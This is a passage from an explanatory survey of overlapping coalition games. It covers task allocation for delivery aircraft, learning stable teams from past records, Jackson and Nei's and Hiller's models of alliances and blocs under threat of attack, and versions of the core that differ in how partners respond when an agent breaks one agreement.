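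In a longer version of this work with Zick, Chalkiadakis and colleagues extend the method to networks with some loops. The running time grows with Wᵏ, where W is the largest number of units that any agent has and k is the network's treewidth, which measures how far the network is from being a tree. If agents have up to 10 hours each, this factor is 10 for a chain of agents (treewidth 1), 100 for a ring (treewidth 2), and a billion for ten agents that can all work with one another (treewidth 9).

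The method therefore suits agents with a few regular partners much better than an open market in which any agent can hire any other. Chalkiadakis and colleagues also study linear bottleneck games, which do not need a sparse network. In these games, a job's profit is proportional to the smallest contribution from any agent the job requires. They always have a stable outcome, and standard linear programming can find the best division of time.

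### Delivery aircraft

Engineers now use overlapping coalitions in a wide range of systems. *A Characterized Softmax for Distributing Standing Across Multiple Affiliations* (2026) lists recent applications to edge computing, where devices near the user share processing work, and to suppliers in electricity markets. *An Overlapping Coalition Game Approach for Collaborative Block Mining* (2025) uses the approach for a blockchain network and cites its revenue advantages. Judging the size of such advantages requires knowing which alternatives each system was tested against.

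In *Heterogeneous AAV Logistics Task Allocation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) plan pickups and deliveries by unmanned aircraft. Each task has a weight and a time window, and new tasks appear while the aircraft are flying. The aircraft that carry a task's load form its coalition. In one simulation, a 60 kg pickup needed all four aircraft, with capacities of 30, 10, 10 and 10 kg. Each aircraft flies to its tasks one after another, so it belongs to several coalitions in the sense that part of its schedule is reserved for each.

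The aircraft take turns revising the plan. On each turn, a neural network proposes a task for that aircraft to add or drop. Zhou and colleagues trained the network by reinforcement learning so that it would account for how a choice affects later tasks. The system accepts a change only if it lowers a combined measure of undelivered weight, delay and the expense of flying. Zhou and colleagues prove that the process ends in a plan that no single aircraft can improve by changing its own part.

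Zhou and colleagues ran 1,000 random simulations across four sizes of problem. In the largest, with 32 aircraft and 80 tasks, their learned method had an average cost 39.76 percent lower than the next best method. That method also formed overlapping coalitions but chose tasks by fixed rules, so the difference measures the benefit of learning to choose tasks, not the benefit of overlap. In a single run of the same size, the learned method often formed smaller coalitions for heavy loads because it made better use of the aircraft that could carry more.

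The study also tested a genetic algorithm and a contract net, in which agents bid for tasks. Even a method that formed overlapping coalitions by choosing tasks at random had a cost 8.67 percent lower on average than the contract net. This comparison is the study's closest test of overlap, but the two methods assign tasks quite differently. None of the five methods limited each aircraft to one coalition while keeping the rest of the system the same.

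### Learning from past teams

The systems above work only if the value of each coalition is known. Overlap makes this value harder to learn, since it may depend on how much time each member gives as well as on who the members are. In work from February 2026, Cohen asks whether a manager can find stable teams from old records alone, without running trial projects.

In Cohen's model, agents choose from a list of candidate coalitions. Each pair of agents has a value for working together, which can differ between coalitions. For example, two consultants may cooperate well on logistics but clash over finance. A structure is Nash stable if no agent can gain by changing only its own choice of coalitions.

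The algorithm averages the records for each pair and adds a margin of error, which is wide for pairs that have seldom worked together. It then assumes that each agent's present coalitions are as bad as the margins allow and the alternatives as good. It searches for a structure in which no agent has much to gain by moving, even under these assumptions. The error from limited data shrinks with the square root of the number of records, so halving it requires four times as many.

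The records must also include coalitions of every size that could result when one agent moves away from a stable structure. Cohen proves that if any such size is missing, no algorithm can guarantee a nearly stable structure, however many records it has.

Cohen tested the algorithm on artificial games with 5 to 25 agents and between 100 and 30,000 records. It found structures that were close to stable when the records came from agents that chose their coalitions at random, but failed when only one agent had varied its choices. The tests show that a manager can learn nearly stable overlapping teams from good records. They don't show that such teams earn more than exclusive ones, because they only compare two ways of collecting data.

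Overlap also has fewer drawbacks in Cohen's model than it usually does. An agent's payoff is the sum of what it gets from all its coalitions, and joining a second one does not reduce what it gets from the first. By contrast, a consultant with two projects would normally have less time for each.

Mamakos and Chalkiadakis account for agents that divide their effort among coalitions. In one example, agent 1 puts half its resource into a coalition and would earn 50 alone. If agent 2 joins with all of its resource, the coalition earns only 12.5 because the two work together badly. Agents do not know in advance which partners are good. Each agent records its past coalitions as text documents that list who contributed and whether the coalition made a gain or a loss. It then uses software that finds topics in text to learn which partners tend to be in coalitions that gain. This method worked far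 better than two reinforcement-learning methods, but those also formed overlapping coalitions.

To isolate the effect of overlap, a test would keep the agents, tasks and learning method the same and change only the number of coalitions each agent may join. Cohen's model would suit this test because it covers both exclusive and overlapping coalitions. The test would have to include the loss from dividing an agent's time, because otherwise letting agents join more coalitions could never lower the best attainable total.

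## The case that the threat of attack decides which structure lasts

The task games in the case for overlapping coalitions leave out attacks, but an agent that divides its time between two teams gains only if it can keep what it earns. In Jackson and Nei's model of military alliances, agents want allies for protection, and a network lasts only if nobody can profit by attacking. The agents are countries, but the argument depends only on their strengths, their alliances and what they gain from war or trade.

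### Who can attack whom

Each group of agents C has a collective strength M(C), such as the sum of its members' strengths. Adding a member never makes a group weaker. If C attacks a group D, it wins when

M(C) > γ × M(D).

Here γ is the defensive advantage. If γ is 2, attackers must be more than twice as strong as the defenders to win, and if γ is below 1, attackers can beat a stronger group. γ can differ between groups, to account for defenses such as a mountain border or a nuclear arsenal.

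Alliances determine who fights on each side. An attack needs a leader, which can bring any of its allies, even if those allies are not allied with each other. The target's allies defend it, except for any that have joined the attack. An alliance in this model therefore lets two agents coordinate but does not commit them to anything. An agent is vulnerable if some leader and its allies could defeat both the agent and its remaining defenders.

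Jackson and Nei call a network war-stable if it meets three conditions:

1. No agent is vulnerable.
2. No two agents can form a new alliance that would let them, with their allies, defeat another agent.
3. Every alliance is necessary, so an agent that dropped one would become vulnerable.

The third condition holds because every alliance is at least a slight burden on its members, so they drop any that add nothing to their safety.

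### Five agents in a ring

Suppose five equally strong agents, numbered 1 to 5, form a ring in which each is allied with its two neighbors, and let γ be 2. No attack can succeed, because a leader can bring at most two allies, and these three attackers would face the target and its one remaining ally. Every alliance is also necessary. If agent 1 dropped agent 2, its only ally would be agent 5, and agent 4 could lead agents 3 and 5 against agent 1.

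The ring fails the second condition because agents 3 and 5 can form an alliance, which lets agent 3 lead agents 2, 4 and 5 against agent 1. Agent 1's only allies are agents 2 and 5, so it faces all four attackers alone. It would survive only if γ were at least 4, but then it could hold off everyone else without help and would have no reason to spend resources on alliances.

| Defensive advantage γ | What breaks the ring |
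|---|---|
| Below 1.5 | Three agents can already defeat a fourth and its remaining ally |
| From 1.5 to just under 3 | Agents 3 and 5 can form an alliance and defeat agent 1 |
| From 3 to just under 4 | The same attack works, and each agent could also safely drop an alliance |
| 4 or more | Every agent is safe alone, so none needs its alliances |

Jackson and Nei prove that every other network has the same problem. If an agent i needs its alliance with another agent k, then some agent j could lead an attack that would defeat i if k stopped defending it. Agent j cannot already be allied with k, because it could then have brought k into the attack and won. But j can offer k an alliance. If k accepts, the defenders lose k and the attackers lose nothing, so the attack succeeds and j profits from the new alliance.

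So with three or more agents, no network that contains any alliances is war-stable, whatever the agents' strengths and the value of γ. The empty network, which has no alliances, is war-stable only if the two strongest agents together could not defeat the weakest. This requires γ to be at least 2 if all agents are equally strong, and at least 9 if there are three agents with strengths of 5, 4 and 1.

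A single bloc of all the agents does no better than the ring. In a bloc of n equal agents, the other n − 1 can attack any one member unless γ is at least n − 1, in which case no agent needs the bloc. The grand coalition did better in the contest model of Bloch and colleagues because its members followed a fixed rule for sharing the prize. Here the members have no such rule, and membership doesn't protect them from each other.

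Jackson and Nei apply the theorem to nuclear weapons. If every country had them, each might be safe alone, and the stable outcome would be a world without alliances. Nuclear weapons alone therefore cannot explain why many alliances last in a world where few countries have them.

### Alliances that also pay

Jackson and Nei then let allies trade with each other. An agent with d partners earns f(d) − c × d, where f(d) is its gain from trade and c is the cost of each partnership. Each further partner adds no more to the gain from trade than the one before, and eventually adds less than c, so there is a best number of partners, d\*.

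Suppose the first partner is worth 14, the second 12, the third 10, and so on, while each partnership costs 3. The sixth partner is worth 4, which is more than it costs, but the seventh is worth only 2, so the best number is six. An agent with six partners gains 54 and keeps 36 after subtracting costs of 18. The formula applies to any benefit that an agent gets from a partner and would lose along with that partner, such as a share in a joint job, and not only to goods that cross a border.

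An attack now requires attackers that are strong enough to win and would not be worse off after winning. They divide the spoils equally, but any attacker that traded with the victim loses that trade. One agent's refusal can therefore prevent an attack.

Jackson and Nei illustrate this with two trios, 1-2-3 and 4-5-6, joined by alliances between 1 and 4, 2 and 5, and 3 and 6. If γ is below 1.5 and agents 1 and 5 form an alliance, agents 1, 2 and 5 can together defeat agent 3, whose only remaining ally is agent 6. But agent 2 would then have two trading partners instead of three, and agent 5 would have four but want only three. If either loses more than its share of the spoils, the attack does not happen.

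A network is war and trade stable if it allows no attack of this kind, no two agents can both profit from a new alliance, and no agent can safely profit by dropping one. For identical agents that each have d\* allies, Jackson and Nei prove two results:

- If no two agents have more than k allies in common, and k is less than d\* − 1, the network is stable when γ ≥ (d\* + 1)/(d\* − k − 1), however large the spoils.
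- If the spoils from conquering an agent are at most 2[f(d\*) − f(d\* − 1) − c], the network is stable when γ ≥ (d\* + 1)/(d\* − 1), whatever its shape.

In the first result, trade matters only because it gives agents a reason to keep alliances they could safely drop. In the second, it also deters them from attacking their partners.

### Six allies each

The two results lead to different conclusions about closed blocs. Suppose every agent has equal strength and six allies. The agents could form closed blocs of seven, where each member is allied with every other member and with nobody else. Any member's six allies are also allied with each other, so they can all attack it together. It has no allies outside the bloc, so it survives only if γ is at least 6. If the attackers can first recruit an agent from another bloc, γ must be at least 7.

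Now suppose no two agents have more than one ally in common. If one of the target's allies leads an attack, it can bring its five other allies and one new recruit, for a total of seven attackers. At most one of those five is also the target's ally, and the recruit may be another, so the target keeps at least three allies. Seven attackers then face at least four defenders, and a γ of 7/4 is enough to stop them. A leader that is not allied with the target can gather at most eight attackers against five defenders, which is a lower ratio.

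Such a network needs at least 31 agents. Each agent is a shared ally of 15 pairs of agents, and no pair may have a second shared ally, so there must be at least 15 pairs for every agent. A compromise is possible with 16 agents arranged in a four-by-four grid, where each is allied with everyone in its own row and column. Each agent then belongs to two groups of four, and no two agents share more than two allies.

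| Arrangement with six allies each | Agents needed | Most allies that two agents share | γ that makes it safe whatever the spoils |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed bloc | 7 | 5 | 6, or 7 if attackers can recruit an outsider |
| Grid of overlapping groups of four | 16 | 2 | 7/3 |
| No two agents share more than one ally | At least 31 | 1 | 7/4 |

Overlap protects an agent here because its allies in one group have few ties to its allies in the other, so a leader from the agent's row cannot easily recruit members of its column against it.

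The advantage is larger if attackers need closer coordination. Jackson and Nei study a version in which all the attackers must be allied with one another, but the target's defenders need only be allied with the target. In the grid, three members of an agent's row can attack it, but its three allies in the same column will defend it. With four defenders, including the target, against three attackers, the target is safe if γ is at least 3/4, even though this value favours attackers. The closed bloc still needs a γ of 6, because its members are all allied with one another and can attack together.

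In this version, the grid can be stable without trade, but only if γ is at least 3/4 and below 1. If an agent dropped an ally in its row, three defenders would face three attackers from its column, and the attackers would win if γ were below 1. An advantage for attackers thus gives every agent a reason to keep all its alliances. Once γ reaches 1, some alliances are unnecessary for defence, and agents need trade as a reason to keep them.

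Closed blocs become viable when trade deters partners from attacking each other. An attack needs at least two agents, so each attacker gets at most half the spoils. If that half is worth no more than one trading partner, no agent will attack a partner unless it gains a replacement at the same time. Only the two agents that form a new alliance can gain a replacement, so at most two of the target's six allies will join an attack. The worst case is seven attackers against five defenders, so a γ of 7/5 is enough for any arrangement with six allies each, including closed blocs.

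The limit on the spoils is strict, however. In the numerical example, losing one of six partners leaves an agent only 4 − 3 = 1 worse off, so the spoils can be no more than 2. A closed bloc could tolerate somewhat more, because at a γ of 7/5 it takes five members to overpower a sixth and its one remaining ally. Each attacker would get a fifth of the spoils, so spoils below 5 would not tempt them. Both limits are small compared with the 36 that each agent earns in total from trade.

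The limit is low because partners in the model are interchangeable, so an attacker loses only the least valuable partnership. If each partner supplied something no other could, an attacker would lose much more. The case for closed blocs therefore depends on each member offering the others something they can't get elsewhere, while the first result for overlapping networks holds however large the spoils are.

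### When coercion produces separate blocs

Hiller (2017), in *Friends and enemies*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, using a model in which agents make friends to take payoffs from weaker enemies. Each agent treats every other agent as a friend or an enemy. Both agents must agree to a friendship, but either one can start a conflict.

An agent's total strength is its own strength plus that of its friends. In each conflict, the stronger side takes a payoff from the weaker side. The amount increases with the winner's strength and decreases with the victim's. Starting a conflict reduces the attacker's payoff, and the conflict itself may reduce both sides' payoffs.

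In a Nash equilibrium, where no agent gains by changing only its own choices, either all the agents are friends or they divide into blocs of unequal strength. Agents in the same bloc are friends and treat all others as enemies, and stronger blocs take from weaker ones.

Stronger agents have a reason to choose the same victims. Suppose that i and j are friends and equally strong. Agent i coerces k but is friends with l, while j coerces l but is friends with k. If i earns no more than j, it can copy j's choices. It is then as strong as j was, but l is weaker because it has lost i as a friend, so i takes more from l than j did. Agents keep making such changes until friends have the same enemies, so no one has friends in two rival groups.

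In Hiller's example of five equal agents, an agent that starts a conflict loses 1. Each member of a group of four can take 7 from a lone agent, and each member of a trio can take 2 from each member of a pair. The following three structures are all equilibria.

| Structure | Each agent in the larger group | Each agent in the smaller group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five are friends | 0 | None | 0 |
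| Three against two | 2 | −6 | −6 |
| Four against one | 6 | −28 | −4 |

Universal friendship gives the highest total because coercion only moves payoffs between agents and loses some in the process. But if several agents can change their choices together, only the group of four against one survives, and only when the lone agent has enough to take. If each of the four took only 4 from the lone agent, three of them could raise their payoffs from 3 to 4 by attacking the fourth as well as the lone agent, and no structure would then survive joint changes. A closed bloc in this model has the same weakness as the bloc of seven, since some members may gain by attacking another member.

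The number of blocs depends on how much an extra friend adds to the payoff. If a small advantage in strength is nearly as profitable as a large one, several blocs can exist, as long as each is larger than all the smaller ones combined, as with blocs of 1, 2 and 4 members. If the payoff rises almost in proportion to strength, at most two blocs can exist.

Social psychologists described this pattern before economists did. *Structural balance in complex networks* (2026) traces it to Fritz Heider's theory of balance, which Cartwright and Harary later expressed in terms of networks. The strong version of the theory allows at most two hostile groups, and the weak version allows any number. Hiller also cites a study by Huitsing and colleagues in which children who bullied the same victims tended to like each other. The study did not find the same balance in children's general likes and dislikes.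 Hiller takes this as a sign that bullying produces the balance.

### Why the two models disagree

The difference is clearest with three equal agents, where A is friends with both B and C, but B and C are not friends with each other. In Jackson and Nei's model, B and C may have no alliance. In Hiller's model, they must be enemies, even though each has one friend and neither can take anything from the other. Whichever of them started the conflict would do better to make peace, so this structure cannot last.

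Hiller attributes the fully connected blocs to two assumptions, that alliances cost nothing and that agents cannot be neutral. In an extension with costly alliances and neutral relationships, some equilibria with conflict do not consist of fully connected blocs, but no agent is allied with two agents that are fighting each other. Groups can therefore overlap under coercion as long as they are not enemies.

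Hiller also assumes that agents gain more from a victim that has fewer friends, which explains why friends choose the same enemies. If the payoff were the same however many friends the victim had, agents would gain nothing from isolating it. Hiller proves that equilibria can then exist in which agents do not sort neatly into blocs. The argument for separate blocs is therefore strongest where agents can keep taking from weaker ones, where victims yield more once they lose their friends, and where nobody can stay out of the conflict.

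The two models also describe different kinds of outcome. Jackson and Nei look for networks in which no attack takes place, while Hiller looks for patterns that persist while some agents coerce others. A group of agents could meet Jackson and Nei's standard by avoiding war, or Hiller's by settling into steady exploitation.

### How far the results depend on their assumptions

The theorem that rules out war-stable alliances assumes that alliances take resources to maintain. If they didn't, no agent would have a reason to drop one, and the third condition would no longer matter. The network in which no two agents share more than one ally would then be safe at a γ of 7/4 without any trade. When alliances do take resources, each agent has a reason to drop one of its six and could do so safely, but if all the agents kept dropping alliances, they would lose the protection they need. The assumption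 is reasonable for agents that must read each other's plans and messages, since each alliance then uses some of their resources.

Jackson and Nei also let agents add or drop only one alliance at a time. Allowing several changes at once would not make any more networks war-stable, because it only gives groups more ways to deviate. But it would weaken the results with trade. In the network with at most one shared ally, a leader allied with the target could recruit two of the target's other allies at once. Eight attackers would then face three defenders, and stopping them would require a γ of 8/3 instead of 7/4. The spoils would have to be large enough to make the extra alliances worthwhile for the recruits, but the first result is supposed to hold for spoils of any size.

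Another simplification is that each agent's strength is fixed. In the contest over a prize of 36, a united group of five spent no more on fighting than a single opponent did, so extra members added nothing to its strength. When agents choose their effort, the results seem closer to Hiller's. *Rent Seeking and Power Hierarchies* studies agents that decide how hard to fight each enemy. The only stable network divides them into groups, and each agent fights everyone outside its group and no one inside it.

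*A Noncooperative Model of Contest Network Formation* (2019) assumes that one agent can start a contest but both must agree to end it. Even so, the stable network contains no contests if the first unit of effort costs at least as much as it can win.

In Hiller's *Supplement to "Friends and enemies"* (2017), agents produce output at a cost and then compete for shares of the total, and they still sort into blocs under a simple condition. Pandey's *A model of signed network formation with heterogeneous players* (2021) gives agents different strengths, so an agent's power depends on who its allies are, not just how many it has. An agent with one strong ally may be safer than an agent with six weak ones, so the results of a comparison that assumes equal strengths may not hold when strengths differ.

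Foresight could change the result more than any of these. In Jackson and Nei's model, an agent attacks whenever it can win and profit, without considering who might attack it next. Cai and Kimya (2023), in *Stability of alliance networks*, let agents anticipate that one attack may lead to others. They show that peace is then possible without trade if the agents divide into two separate networks. Neither network attacks the other, because its own members might then fight each other. Members of the same network don't fight each other, because the other network might then attack them.

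This is the best support in these models for rival blocs as a way to keep the peace, since fear of the other bloc helps hold each one together. However, foresight does not always bring stability. *The Stabilizing Role of Global Alliances in the Dynamics of Coalition Forming* (2013) describes three countries in conflict whose arrangement is stable if they consider only immediate gains. If they look further ahead, each accepts a short-term loss to pursue the arrangement it likes best, and because those arrangements differ, the countries never settle.

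Real agents may fall between the two extremes. *A Noncooperative Model of Contest Network Formation* cites experiments by Kirchsteiger and colleagues which suggest that people forming networks have only limited foresight, even in much simpler settings. The peace in Cai and Kimya's model might be fragile among such agents, because it holds only if they foresee the later conflicts and believe that others do too.

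Jackson and Nei raise a similar doubt about collective security, in which all countries punish any aggressor. Each country must trust the others to refuse attacks they would gain from and to punish aggressors even at a loss to themselves. If agents could commit to both, even a closed bloc would be safe with a low γ. The requirement of 6 for a bloc of seven comes from assuming that agents cannot make these commitments.

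In the model, an attacker also keeps its other partners. In the numerical example, an agent that helps to conquer one of its six partners loses trade worth 1, and the remaining five keep trading with it as before. If they all cut it off, it would lose the full 36.

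## What an agent that breaks one agreement loses in its others

An agent that leaves an exclusive coalition loses everything it received there. An agent in several coalitions can leave one and try to stay in the rest, so its loss depends on how its partners in those other coalitions respond.

*Arbitration and Stability in Cooperative Games with Overlapping Coalitions* (Zick, Markakis and Elkind, 2014) gives the example of a vendor with 3 tons of sugar who has agreed to sell 1 ton to one buyer for $500 and 2 tons to another for $900. A third buyer then offers $700 for 1 ton. Cancelling the $500 sale raises the vendor's income from $1,400 to $1,600 if the second buyer stays. If the second buyer hears about it and cancels too, the vendor is left with $700 and 2 tons of unsold sugar. If nobody else wants that sugar, breaking the first agreement raises the vendor's expected income only when the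 chance of losing the second buyer is below 2 in 9.

### Three responses to a breach

Chalkiadakis and colleagues define three versions of the core for overlapping coalitions. The versions differ in what a group of deviating agents gets from coalitions it shares with agents outside the group.

- **Conservative core:** the deviators get nothing from any coalition with outsiders, including coalitions they have left untouched. They can gain only from what they earn among themselves.
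- **Refined core:** the deviators keep their share of every coalition to which they contribute exactly what they did before. They get nothing from a coalition if they have changed their contribution to it at all.
- **Optimistic core:** the deviators can reduce their contribution to a coalition and still get something from it. The outsiders in that coalition first take what they received before, and the deviators take whatever is left.

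A more lenient response to deviation makes deviating more attractive, so fewer outcomes are stable. The optimistic core is therefore contained in the refined core, which is contained in the conservative core.

### Two agents and two jobs

In one example from the case for overlap, agent 1 has 4 units of time and agent 2 has 6. A job that needs 5 units pays 15, and a job that needs 4 units pays 10. Alone, agent 1 earns 10 and agent 2 earns 15. Together they can do two 5-unit jobs, A and B, and earn 30.

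Suppose agent 1 gives 1 unit to job A and 3 to job B, while agent 2 gives 4 to A and 2 to B. If agent 2 gets 8 from A and 6 from B, its total is 14, and it would do better alone. If it gets 7 from B instead, each agent gets 15 in total. Agent 2 then gains nothing by leaving both jobs, and agent 1 would get only 10 alone, so this outcome is in the conservative core.

This outcome is not in the refined core, because agent 2 can gain by taking its 4 units out of A and using them to do a 4-unit job alone. It loses the 8 it received from A and earns 10 from the new job. If agent 1 carries on with B as before, agent 2 also keeps its 7 from B, so its total rises from 15 to 17, while agent 1's total falls from 15 to 8.

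The agents can prevent this by dividing their time evenly, so that each job gets 2 units from agent 1 and 3 from agent 2. An agent that leaves one job then frees too little time for any other job. If A pays 3 to agent 1 and 12 to agent 2, and B pays 12 to agent 1 and 3 to agent 2, each agent still gets 15, and the outcome is in the refined core.

But this outcome is not stable under the optimistic response. Agent 2 can withdraw 1 unit from A, which leaves 4 units there, enough for a job that pays 10. Agent 1 still gets 3 from A, and agent 2 keeps the other 7. Agent 2 also withdraws its 3 units from B, adds the unit from A, and earns 10 alone. Its total is again 17, while agent 1 is left with 3.

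A more equal division of the pay also removes this opportunity. Suppose A pays 7 to agent 1 and 8 to agent 2, and B pays 8 to agent 1 and 7 to agent 2, so each agent receives 15. If agent 2 tries the same move, agent 1 takes 7 of the 10 that A now earns, leaving agent 2 with 3 from A and 13 in total. Shrinking B and leaving A would give agent 2 only 12. Agent 1 has too little time to gain from any such move, so this outcome is in all three cores.

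| Time each job gets from agents 1 and 2 | Pay from A to agents 1 and 2 | Pay from B to agents 1 and 2 | Conservative | Refined | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 1 and 4; B: 3 and 2 | 7 and 8 | 9 and 6 | Unstable | Unstable | Unstable |
| A: 1 and 4; B: 3 and 2 | 7 and 8 | 8 and 7 | Stable | Unstable | Unstable |
| A: 2 and 3; B: 2 and 3 | 3 and 12 | 12 and 3 | Stable | Stable | Unstable |
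| A: 2 and 3; B: 2 and 3 | 7 and 8 | 8 and 7 | Stable | Stable | Stable |

In the last three rows both agents get 15. Under the lenient responses, stability depends on how each agent's time and pay are divided among the jobs, as well as on the totals.

### The theorem on the conservative core

Let v\*(S) be the most that the members of a group S can earn in total by forming coalitions among themselves, overlapping or not. Write pⱼ for agent j's total payoff from all its coalitions. Chalkiadakis and colleagues prove that an outcome is in the conservative core if and only if, for every group S,

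the sum of pⱼ over the members of S ≥ v\*(S).

In the example, v\* is 10 for agent 1, 15 for agent 2 and 30 for the two together. The conservative core therefore contains every outcome in which the agents earn 30 in total and agent 1 gets between 10 and 15.

The theorem looks like the condition for the classic core, but it is harder to prove because agents can receive pay only from coalitions they contribute to. A group might therefore be able to earn more in total but unable to share the gain among all its members. In an example from Zick and colleagues, three agents earn 1 each alone, and any larger group earns 6 in total. If all three work together and get 2 each, they could raise the total to 7 by splitting into a pair and a single agent, but the single agent would get only 1. The pair could still gain by leaving and taking 3 each.

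The proof shows that some part of the group can always gain in this way. If a group could earn more in total, its new earnings can be divided so that the combined shortfall of the members that lose is as small as possible. An agent that gains can pass money to the other members of any coalition that pays it. This money cannot reach a losing agent, even through other agents, because the shortfall could then be reduced further. The gaining agents and everyone their money can reach must therefore get all their income from coalitions among themselves. They can leave without the others, and a small transfer from the gaining agents makes each of them better off.

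When S contains all the agents, the theorem requires their payoffs to add up to v\*(N), the highest attainable total, so every outcome in the conservative core maximises total value. The same is true of outcomes in the refined and optimistic cores, since both lie inside the conservative core.

The theorem has four assumptions:

1. A coalition's value never falls when its members contribute more.
2. Small changes in contributions cause only small changes in value.
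3. The agents' total earnings have an upper limit.
4. There is a number U such that the agents never need more than U coalitions. For any outcome with more, another with at most U leaves no agent worse off.

The fourth assumption rules out cases like that of the agent that could always earn slightly more by dividing its time further. Jobs with a minimum requirement violate the second assumption, because a 5-unit job pays nothing for 4.9 units. Chalkiadakis and colleagues therefore give a separate proof that stable outcomes in such task games maximise total value. If another set of jobs had a higher total value, the agents could do those jobs with everyone contributing to each one. Each agent could then take pay from any job, so they could divide the gain so that all of them benefit.

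The theorem doesn't guarantee that a stable outcome exists, and allowing coalitions to overlap can remove one. In an example from Chalkiadakis and colleagues, three agents have 9, 1 and 1 units of time. A large job needs 8 units and pays 100, and a small job needs 2 units and pays 1. With exclusive coalitions, it is stable for agent 1 to do the large job alone and the other two to share the small one. With overlap, agent 1 can also offer its spare unit to either of the others. Agent 1 can earn 100 alone and the other two can earn 1 together, so a stable outcome must give them at least that much, which uses up the whole 101. One of the two then gets at most ½. That agent can leave with agent 1 and do the small job, keeping ⅔ and giving agent 1 ⅓ on top of its 100. No outcome is therefore stable, even when agents that deviate lose all their ties to the others.

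Zick and colleagues find that an overlapping game has a non-empty conservative core exactly when the core is non-empty in an ordinary game with exclusive coalitions where each group S earns v\*(S). So if every breach ends all of an agent's ties, overlapping coalitions are as hard to stabilise as a bloc that can run the same jobs through internal teams. The researchers conclude that the overlapping model is most useful where agents can expect to leave one project without their partners in other projects boycotting them.

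### Arbitration functions

Zick and colleagues generalise the three responses with an arbitration function. For each coalition that contains both deviators and outsiders, the function gives the amount the coalition pays the deviators. This amount may depend on the original outcome, who deviated, and how much they withdrew from every coalition. It can be negative, which represents a fine.

Zick and colleagues impose two conditions on what deviators can get from a coalition they share with outsiders. The deviators can get at most what is left after the outsiders receive their former payoffs, and a larger group that withdraws more can't get more than a smaller group that withdraws less. An outcome is then stable if and only if every group already gets at least as much as it could by deviating, counting both what it would earn with the resources it frees and what the arbitration function would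 award it.

A fourth response in this framework, called sensitive, falls between conservative and refined. An agent harmed in one coalition stops paying the deviators in all the coalitions it belongs to, while unharmed agents carry on as before. A companion paper by Zick, Chalkiadakis and colleagues gives the example of an agent 3 that has one project with agent 1, one with agent 2, and one with both. If agent 3 leaves the project with agent 1, it loses its pay from the other two projects under the conservative response. Under the sensitive response it loses its pay from the project with both agents but keeps its pay from the one with agent 2, and under the refined response it keeps its pay from both projects.

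Under a lenient response, the way an agent's pay is divided among its projects also matters. In the two-agent example with uneven time, agent 2 left job A because A paid it 8 for time that could earn 10 elsewhere. If A paid it 10 and B paid it 5, its total would still be 15, but it could no longer gain by leaving A. Under the conservative response, only the total matters, so high pay from one project can make up for low pay from another.

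Sometimes no division of the payments is enough to make an arrangement stable. Chalkiadakis and colleagues describe three agents with 8 units of time each. A large job needs 6 units from every agent and pays 300, while a small job needs any 4 units and pays 2. Under the refined response, the agents can reach a stable outcome by wasting some time. Two of them put an unneeded seventh unit into the large job, which leaves exactly the 4 units the small job needs, so no agent can be left out of it. An agent that took back its seventh unit would lose its 100 from the large job.

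Under the optimistic response, an agent loses nothing by taking back its surplus. Any two agents then have 4 spare units between them and can do the small job without the third. Any agent that gets a share of the small job risks losing it to the other two, so no outcome is stable, even though the dispute is over only 2 and the whole arrangement is worth 302.

Stability under a lenient response is easier to achieve when work divides smoothly. Zick and colleagues prove that the refined core is never empty if the best attainable total rises in exact proportion to the agents' contributions, so half the time brings half the return. Linear bottleneck games have stable outcomes even under a highly lenient response.

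Lenience also makes stability harder to check. Under the conservative response, a group only has to work out what it could earn by itself, but under the refined response it also has to choose which joint projects to leave. A group with 20 joint projects has more than a million possible choices. Chalkiadakis and colleagues prove that when all the numbers in a task game are small, checking the conservative core is easy, but checking the refined or optimistic core is still computationally hard.

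A contract can replace a boycott with a fine. Agent 2 no longer profits from moving from 15 to 17 if it has to pay a fine of 2. Under full compensation it would have to pay 7, the amount that agent 1 loses. A rule of full compensation would make every outcome with the highest total stable. Deviators cannot raise the total, so they can gain only at the outsiders' expense, and compensation takes that gain away. The optimistic response protects outsiders much less because it preserves their pay only in projects from which the deviators still draw pay, not in projects the deviators abandon. Both compensation and contracts between learning agents need someone to enforce them.

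### Would the partners really punish?

In the two-agent example, the harsh response is credible. After agent 2 leaves job A, agent 1 gets 8 from B and has 1 unit of time to spare. If agent 1 also ends B, it has all 4 units back and can earn 10 alone. Agent 2 then gets only the 15 it could earn alone, so it gains nothing from the breach. The lenient and optimistic responses would both cost agent 1 money, and the optimistic one would leave it with only 3.

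A partner that wasn't harmed has less reason to punish. The second sugar buyer lost nothing when the vendor cancelled the first sale. If the next cheapest 2 tons cost $950, a boycott would cost that buyer $50. The buyer might still walk away for fear that the vendor will cancel its sale too, but a vendor who expects it to care only about price can ignore the threat of a boycott. If there is no contract and no reputation to protect, the sensitive response seems more realistic than the conservative one.

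Other versions of the core differ in how far they let agents rely on threats that would hurt the agents carrying them out. The alpha-core, which *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) applies to bargaining, allows threats that deter groups from leaving and is the largest possible core. *The w-value* (2025), on pollution control, uses the gamma-core (unrelated to the defensive advantage γ), in which the agents outside a departing group act separately, each doing what is best for itself. The bloc of six in the contest over a prize also relied on the assumption that the remaining agents would act separately.

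*Cooperative Concurrent Games* (2023) gives an example of an outcome that is in the core only because of a threat the punisher would not want to carry out. It proposes a "strong core", in which the agents left behind punish a deviation only if they end up no worse off than before it. That standard seems too strict for the two-agent example, because agent 1 cannot recover its original 15 but still prefers the 10 it gets by punishing to the 8 it gets by carrying on.

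A threat by several partners to boycott an agent is more credible when breaking an agreement with one of them makes the agent less reliable towards all of them. Suppose four agents all exchange favours with one another. Doing a favour lowers an agent's payoff by 5, and each relationship is worth 2 in future favours. No agent would do a favour to save one relationship, but it would do one to save all three, which are worth 6 together. If A refuses B a favour and the two stop dealing with each other, A's two remaining relationships are worth 4, less than the 5 it would lose by doing a favour. C and D can then expect A to refuse them too, so they lose nothing by cutting it off.

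*Social Capital and Social Quilts* (Jackson, Rodríguez and Tan, 2012) studies favours of this kind, between people who meet too rarely for a single relationship to sustain the exchange. It finds that cooperation survives renegotiation only if any two people who exchange favours have a friend in common. When people are alike, the network consists of fully connected groups that overlap through shared members in a tree-like pattern. This conflicts with the military model, in which an agent was safer when its allies had few ties to each other. The grid of overlapping groups of four is a partial compromise, because every pair of allies in it has two allies in common.

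Even in a closed group, the threat can fail to deter cheating. If A could refuse all three favours at once, it would save 15 and lose only 6, so punishment across agreements works best when opportunities to cheat come one at a time. Punishment also harms agents that did not cheat. In the group of four, B, like A, is left with two relationships, and once A and B drop out, C and D have too little at stake to keep helping each other.

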